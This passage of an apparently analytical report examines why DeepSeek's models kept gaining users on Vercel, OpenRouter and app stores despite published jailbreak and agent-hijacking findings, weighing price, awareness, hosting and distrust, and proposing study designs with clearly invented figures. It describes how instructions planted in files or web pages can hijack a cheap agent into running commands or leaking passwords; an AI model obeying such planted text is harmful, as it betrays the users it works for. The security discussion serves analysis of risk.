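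FAR.AI's result concerns misuse by the user, so it doesn't fill the gap CAISI left on hijacking. Neither evaluation covers V4.1-Flash, which took over V4 Pro's API traffic four months later. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that further training had already lifted V4 Flash past V4 Pro on independent tests in July. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports Vercel's estimate that an AI model has a half-life of six weeks, with most traffic on models less than two months old. Testers who need two months to examine a model will therefore often publish results after most of its customers have left.

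### Growth on Vercel

Vercel publishes monthly figures for token traffic through its AI Gateway, which handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. For the months to July, the open-weight columns in the table cover four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Z.ai.

| Month of 2026 | DeepSeek's tokens | DeepSeek's spending | Open-weight tokens | Open-weight spending |
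|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | under 1% | under 0.2% | 11% | under 4% |
| May | 17% | about 1% | – | under 4% |
| June | 22.6% | – | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | about 25% | – | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | – | – | 56% | 14% |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Total volume on the gateway also doubled between May and July, so DeepSeek's tokens roughly tripled in those two months, after CAISI and FAR.AI had published their results. In July, V4 Flash alone handled nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens, 70% more than any other model.

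*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives only the combined open-weight shares for August. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token fell 23.2% that month. DeepSeek probably accounts for a large part of the 56%, but Moonshot and Z.ai were also growing fast, so the August jump can't be credited to DeepSeek alone.

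Some of DeepSeek's rise in share reflected Google's decline. A brief surge gave Google nearly 40% of the gateway's tokens in April, but its share was down to 11% in July. Switching models on the gateway takes one line of code, so customers can drop a model as quickly as they adopted it. Token shares also can't show whether thousands of customers switched or a few very large ones did.

### What 17% of tokens and 1% of spending means

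Vercel calculates spending from each AI company's published list prices so that it can include customers who pay the company directly. Its spending shares may therefore differ from shares of what customers actually paid. DeepSeek had 17% of the tokens and 1% of the spending, so its average token cost about a seventeenth of the gateway's average. Since the 1% is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from an eleventh to a thirty-fourth. Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 65% of the spending in May, so its average token cost about twice the gateway's average and some 35 times DeepSeek's.

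DeepSeek's low share of spending does not by itself show that it got trivial work, because a random sixth of customers' work at a seventeenth of the usual price would have produced much the same shares. The breakdown by type of work is more informative. In May, DeepSeek handled 49% of the tokens that coding agents used, for 4% of the cost, while Anthropic handled 28% for 70% of the cost. By July, DeepSeek's share of coding tokens had fallen to nearly a third, and its share of personal-assistant tokens had more than tripled in a month, with most of the gain coming from Google. Back-office agents, the most expensive kind per token, mostly used Anthropic's models in April and May.

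Vercel infers from prices that teams send low-risk, high-volume tasks to DeepSeek and keep high-stakes work on the most expensive models. Coding doesn't fit this pattern well, because Vercel lists coding agents among its high-stakes uses and DeepSeek had half their tokens. Developers may be splitting single jobs between models. Huxiu's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) retells the case of a programmer in Dallas who pays about $500 a month for Claude and ChatGPT to plan and check his work, and $200 for three Chinese models, none of them DeepSeek's, to do about 90% of the tasks. A gateway would record most of his tokens as going to Chinese models and most of his spending as going to American ones.

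Such a split limits the damage from mistakes, since a better model reviews the cheap one's work, but it protects less against hijacking. The cheap, high-volume part of an agent's job includes reading files, web pages and other people's code, which is where an attacker would plant instructions. By the time the expensive model checks the result, the cheap one may already have run a command or sent out a password. Work that is low-stakes in Vercel's sense can therefore be highly exposed. How exposed it is depends on what each customer lets its agents do, which token counts don't measure.

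Vercel also argues that price alone can't explain the May jump, because cheap models had always been on the gateway and had never processed so many tokens. But V4 Flash launched at prices 8 to 12 times lower than those of even other low-priced models, such as Kimi K2.6, so price may explain more of the jump than Vercel suggests. Other open-weight models won expensive work soon afterwards. In July, Moonshot's and Z.ai's newest models accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open-weight spending, at more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token, while DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved. Customers were therefore willing to give serious work to some Chinese open-weight models. They may have judged DeepSeek's models less able, or too insecure for such work, but spending shares can't distinguish between these explanations.

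### OpenRouter, and the weeks after the October order

OpenRouter's totals show the same rise among a different set of customers. Huxiu cites an analysis of more than 450 trillion tokens from 1 January to 14 June 2026, which found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones by early June. The number of Chinese models among the 50 most used each day rose from five in January 2025 to 20 in May 2026.

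V4.1-Flash still had about 18% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week after the US order became public. This may understate DeepSeek's use, because the figure covers only one version of V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek released another on 17 October, which OpenRouter lists separately (*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*, 2026). A fair comparison would add up the tokens for all of DeepSeek's versions for several weeks before and after 19 October, and would count American business customers separately.

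American platforms kept adding DeepSeek's models. By early November Vercel was offering a faster version of the October release, according to its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 Ultrafast now available on AI Gateway*. At the end of that month Vercel (2026) announced controls that let customers filter providers by the country of their headquarters, along with audits to detect providers that read customers' prompts. The timing may be unrelated to the order. Customers can use the filter to keep their text away from companies based in China, which addresses most governments' complaint about data. If the filter goes by who runs the model rather than who built it, those customers could still use V4.1-Flash on an American host, with any weaknesses in its weights.

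## Explanations for the adoption, tested against the record

Use of DeepSeek's models on developer platforms kept growing for more than a year after researchers first published the models' failures. Customers may have known about the failures and bought anyway because the models were cheap and good. Five other explanations also fit part of the record, and several can be true at once, since different users may use the same model for unrelated reasons. The explanations can be tested because they lead to different predictions.

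| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Buyers had not seen the findings | Customers who read the findings use DeepSeek less than similar customers who didn't |
| Buyers had seen them, but price and capability outweighed them | Informed customers buy anyway, and use follows price and quality |
| The failures didn't threaten the buyer, or the buyer wanted weak refusals | Jailbreak scores change little, hijacking results drive away firms that run agents, and DeepSeek is popular for content that other models refuse |
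| Buyers could repair the model or host it safely | Use moves from DeepSeek's own service to other hosts, and buyers pick filtered or retrained versions |
| Free access and a lack of rivals decided the matter | Use is high where American chatbots are blocked or hard to pay for and low elsewhere, whatever testers publish |
| Buyers distrusted the testers | Findings from neutral testers, or from DeepSeek itself, reduce use more than findings from rivals and the US government |

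### Whether buyers had seen the findings

Ignorance of the test results explains early adoption better than later adoption. The app's first users couldn't have read the jailbreak tests, and Microsoft and Amazon began selling R1 before Cisco released its score for the model. Later, Microsoft kept selling R1 with a warning on the catalogue page about the model's jailbreak results, and V4's customers had 15 months of published findings to read.

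Only 44.5% of American AI users recognised DeepSeek in June 2026, 17 months after its app had reached first place. The figure comes from Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, recruiting them through the online panel Prolific and weighting their answers to match the age and education of American AI users. People who hadn't heard of DeepSeek couldn't have known its model's jailbreak score, so the test findings can have reached only a minority of AI users.

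About 22% of respondents who recognised DeepSeek had used it in the past month (9.7% of the whole sample). The rate was also 22% for Perplexity, an American service that about as many people recognised. If the warnings had deterred many people who knew of DeepSeek, its rate should have been lower. This is weak evidence, because the two services differ in other ways and the published results don't show who had heard of the security findings. The sample also contained only about 190 DeepSeek users. A fifth of them reported having a paid plan, although DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so some may have been thinking of another product.

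Zou found that more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trains on them. People who did know used 0.34 more of five protective measures, such as deleting their history, than similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more measures. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves because they lack information. Causation could also run the other way, since people who look for the privacy settings learn the company's policy in the process.

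### Price and capability

V4's rise on Vercel fits this explanation well because V4 Flash launched at a small fraction of the price of other cheap models. The app's decline in 2025 also fits, since DeepSeek's service was slow. CAISI's finding that GPT-5-mini did similar work for 35% less fits poorly, unless customers compared only list prices.

Three studies of OpenRouter estimate how strongly usage responds to price. Aubakirova and colleagues compare hundreds of models with one another. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares hosts selling the same open model, using 32,539 daily observations. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, follows 53 models for 27 weeks from August 2025. Prices of individual models barely moved in that period, so Lisk groups the models by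 company and class (flagship, balanced or value) and tracks the average price of each group.

| Study | What it compares | Extra tokens for each 1% off the price |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Lisk | Groups of one company's models | 0.78% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | 1.11% |

The first estimate is low because better models tend to be more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. Comparing hosts of the same model avoids this problem and shows that customers respond strongly to price. Part of that response is automatic, because OpenRouter's software sends some requests to a cheaper host without asking. Lisk's figure depends on an assumption about the size of the market outside OpenRouter, and a different assumption raises it to 1.10%.

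Price therefore matters a great deal when customers choose between near-identical products and less when the products differ. None of the three studies measured safety, so they can't show how large a discount would make up for a bad jailbreak score.

Price alone does not explain which models buyers chose in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones but handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. MIT Sloan, where Nagle works, reports that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks miss some differences in ability, or that buyers value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer customer support. Safety findings may have contributed to that caution, but their data can't isolate this effect.

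Open models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. In mid-2026 the investor Tunguz put them at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. Over that period open models became much more capable, but DeepSeek's jailbreak results didn't improve. This makes price and capability a likelier reason for the change than safety, at least among developers who use OpenRouter.

Some developers also left DeepSeek and came back. Aubakirova and colleagues found that among people who started using R1 in April 2025, more were active around the third month than just before that. They think these users tried other models and decided that DeepSeek suited their work better. A free offer or a new version could also have brought them back.

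### Harm to other people, and demand for weak refusals

Most governments behaved as this explanation predicts, banning DeepSeek over their own data and not citing jailbreaks, which mostly harm outsiders.

Hijacking harms the buyer, so under the same explanation, firms running agents would have left DeepSeek after CAISI published its results in September 2025. In May 2026, DeepSeek handled 49% of the tokens that coding agents used on Vercel. Coding agents routinely read other people's code and web pages, so it is hard to argue that hijacking was irrelevant to these customers. They may have limited what their agents could do, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

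There is better evidence that some people wanted a model that refuses less. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens on OpenRouter between May and November 2025. They suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because content filters restrict them less. By contrast, 40% to 60% of the tokens of Alibaba's Qwen models went to programming. In DeepSeek's own test, R1 gave unsafe replies to about three times as many jailbreaks as Qwen2.5 did, so the model that refused less was also more popular for roleplay.

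Price or writing style could explain this difference equally well. Nearly 60% of all roleplay tokens on OpenRouter went to role-playing games and about 15% to adult content, and a stricter model would play most of those games too. The categories are also approximate, because an automatic classifier assigned them from the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. By 2026 coding agents and personal assistants accounted for much of DeepSeek's growth, and their users have little need for a model that writes what others refuse.

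Several readers who commented on Cisco's post called the missing refusals an advantage. One wrote that not blocking prompts "seems like a feature to me". Another thought that R1 was the better model because it was less censored, and that it was more secure than o1 because people could run it on their own hardware. A third suggested that many software developers might prefer a model with fewer guardrails. Other readers thanked Cisco for the warning. One asked why Nvidia and Amazon were offering R1 if its faults were so serious.

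These comments show only that some people held such views within weeks or months of R1's release. Only a few dozen people commented, and some comments are spam. Nobody knows which commenters used DeepSeek.

### Safer hosts and repaired versions

The nearly twentyfold rise in use on third-party hosts by July 2025 fits this explanation, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to faster answers and larger context windows. Few developers downloaded Microsoft's safer, retrained version of R1, which should have attracted customers who cared mainly about repairing the model.

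Customers could easily find another host. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and some of the open models had more than 20 hosts. The study's estimates cover price, speed, delay and context window, but not each host's policy on keeping customers' data, which OpenRouter also publishes. Including that policy would show whether customers paid more for hosts that delete their prompts.

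In 2026 some American firms bought directly from DeepSeek, although they could easily have used its models through hosts outside China. Ramp (2026), which provides businesses with cards and software for paying bills, ranks the suppliers that its customers are starting to buy from. DeepSeek topped the June list, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian wrote that he hadn't expected American firms to use it. The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026* (2026) reports his view that these firms pay DeepSeek directly and send their data through its platform.

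Kharazian warned of the security risks and doubted that the trend would last. The ranking measures growth relative to a supplier's size, so a small supplier can rank first with few new customers. TechRepublic's *US Firms Try DeepSeek as Silicon Valley AI Costs Rise* describes the shift as small compared with the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Firms could also have limited the damage by giving DeepSeek only part of their work. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models on Microsoft's Azure in June 2025 did more than 90% of their work with one of them. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models then, so the finding may not apply to V4's customers.

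### Free access and a lack of rivals

This explanation best fits the app's adoption. Microsoft found that DeepSeek's share was highest in countries where American chatbots are blocked or hard to get. In Zou's survey, where everyone could use ChatGPT for free, 0.6% named DeepSeek as their main assistant and 58% named ChatGPT.

South Korea is a useful case because DeepSeek's competition improved while its app was out of the app stores. Microsoft credits the country's AI boom partly to OpenAI opening GPT-4o to all users in April 2025. That model scored 75 on South Korea's university entrance exam, while the earlier free model had scored 16. ChatGPT's pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli also became a craze there that month. By the time DeepSeek's app returned on 28 April, people who had switched to ChatGPT had less reason to go back. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI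 and may overrate GPT-4o's role, but the improvement in ChatGPT explains DeepSeek's low use later that year at least as well as the privacy warnings do.

A lack of rivals can't explain the growth on OpenRouter and Vercel, where every customer could also use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

### Distrust of the testers

Buyers had some reason to be skeptical of Cisco, Anthropic and CAISI. Cisco sells security products, Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the US commerce secretary presented CAISI's results as proof of American dominance. Some commenters on Cisco's post were skeptical, and one attributed the test to a "corporate agenda". But DeepSeek's own paper confirmed the main result in September 2025. Anyone who saw it and had ignored Cisco only out of distrust should have taken it seriously.

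American companies probably distrust the US government less than Chinese or Russian companies do, so they should have been slower to adopt Chinese models after CAISI's report. Instead, Chinese developers' share of the tokens American businesses used on OpenRouter rose to at least 30% by February 2026. Either these companies weren't relying on CAISI's judgement or they accepted the risk.

People may also trust their own experience of a model more than a stranger's test. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew it but didn't use it. Using Claude may build trust in it, or people may choose it because they already trust it. No one seems to have asked buyers whether they trusted the organisations that tested DeepSeek.

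### Experiments on how people choose a model

The best way to learn whether people would give up a safer model for a cheaper one is to have them choose between models whose features vary at random. Few researchers have run such experiments with AI models, and no published one seems to vary price, ability and a safety score together.

In Zou's survey, each person chose six times between two imaginary assistant plans, or neither. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether people at the company read conversations, whether the company trains its model on them, and whether answers contain advertising. Raising the price by a dollar made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. They were 11.6 points more likely to choose a plan if no one at the company read conversations, so this protection was worth roughly $11 a month to them.

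| Feature | Worth per month | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% of choices |
| No advertising in answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | – | 38% |

DeepSeek trains on its users' chats. By these figures, people would choose an otherwise identical private chatbot over a free one that does this only if the private one cost less than about $3 a month. Most governments that banned DeepSeek worried about Chinese officials reading the chats, which is closer to human review. People valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for ordinary tasks and $15.24 for very sensitive ones. The experiment didn't mention China, though, and people may worry more or less about a country's access laws than about a company's reviewers. People also often spend more when the money is imaginary than they would as real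 customers.

None of the plans came with a jailbreak score, a hijacking rate or a measure of ability. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes software for running this type of experiment and lists earlier experiments on smart homes, care robots, workplace monitoring and the design of AI tools. As described there, none of them tests how buyers weigh a model's safety score.

Gartner's *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek* recommends that companies compare models on accuracy, relevance and safety, and count the cost of security and compliance as well as the price of tokens. It doesn't report how many companies do so, or how much weight they give to safety when a cheaper model fails a test.

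### A before-and-after comparison

A study could use OpenRouter's published token counts to measure how DeepSeek's use changed between the eight weeks before a report on its safety and the eight weeks after. It could then compare that change with the change for similar open models, such as Qwen, Kimi and GLM, whose growth would be a rough estimate of how much DeepSeek would have grown without the report.

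Other open models are a better comparison for DeepSeek than GPT or Claude. Lisk estimated that when one group of models becomes 10% more expensive, use of a typical group of the same kind (open or closed) rises by about 1.3%, and use of a group of the other kind rises by less than 0.1%. The first effect is about 15 times the second, with a 95% interval from 10 to 49. Open models therefore compete for the same customers and are likely to gain or lose from the same changes in demand.

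Suppose a report shows that attackers can easily hijack DeepSeek's agents. All the figures in this table are invented, and both kinds of use grow by 30% for the similar models.

| Trillions of tokens a week | Before | After | Expected without the report | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, coding agents | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 38% |
| DeepSeek, all other use | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 6% |
| DeepSeek, total | 10.0 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 19% |
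| Similar open models, total | 20.0 | 26.0 | – | – |

DeepSeek's total use rose by 5% despite the report, but its share of tokens among these models fell from 33% to 29%. It handled 2.5 trillion fewer tokens a week than it would have if it had kept its share.

The 19% is probably too high, because customers who leave DeepSeek mostly move to the models it is being compared with, which makes those models grow faster. If every lost token went to them, all the models, including DeepSeek, would have grown by about 22% without the report (from 30 to 36.5 trillion tokens in total). DeepSeek would then have reached 12.2 trillion, and the real loss would be 14%. If some of the lost customers went elsewhere, the true figure is between 14% and 19%.

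Breaking the loss down by use and by host helps to separate the explanations. In the invented case, 80% of the loss is among coding agents, which would mean that customers reacted when a fault threatened them, and that many hadn't known about it or had underrated it. An equal loss across all uses would suggest general alarm. After a report on DeepSeek's data handling, a fall on its own service and a matching rise on other hosts would mean that customers had moved the model somewhere safer. No loss would be the hardest result to interpret, because customers might not have heard about the findings, believed them or minded them. The researcher would have to ask them. The comparison can't test the effect of free access or a lack of rivals, since OpenRouter's customers have hundreds of models to choose from.

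A price cut in the same week would prevent the study from isolating the report's effect. If DeepSeek halved its price, Lisk's estimate implies about 72% more tokens and the one from Aubakirova and colleagues about 4%, a range too wide for anyone to subtract the effect of the price. Price changes are common. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts changed the price of open models in 10.5% of weeks, weighted by use. If these changes were independent from week to week, a given host's price would have about a 59% chance of changing at least once in eight weeks.

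A new DeepSeek model would also distort the comparison, because customers rush to try it. So would a free trial or a single large customer that arrives or leaves in the same month. If the report criticised Chinese models in general, the comparison models would lose customers too, and the effect would look smaller than it was. The researcher would need to count all of DeepSeek's versions together, because the company sometimes redirects requests from an old model to a new one. Repeating the calculation for dates on which nobody published anything would also help. If shortfalls of 19% often occur on those dates too, the result is just noise.

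None of the main publication dates since January 2025 meets these conditions. Cisco published its test 11 days after R1's release. The day before CAISI published its first evaluation, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp and cut its prices by more than half. FAR.AI's jailbreak results came out less than three weeks after V4 and two weeks before a 75% price cut. DeepSeek released a new version of V4.1-Flash two days before the Homeland Security order became public.

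A platform could avoid the problem by sending a short summary of the findings to a random half of its DeepSeek customers and comparing the two halves a month later. Both halves would face the same prices and new releases, so those factors could not explain a difference. Some summaries could name CAISI as the source and others DeepSeek's own paper, to test whether distrust of the American government matters. OpenRouter charges customers a percentage of what they spend, so it would lose very little if the warning led some of them to switch from DeepSeek to a more expensive model.
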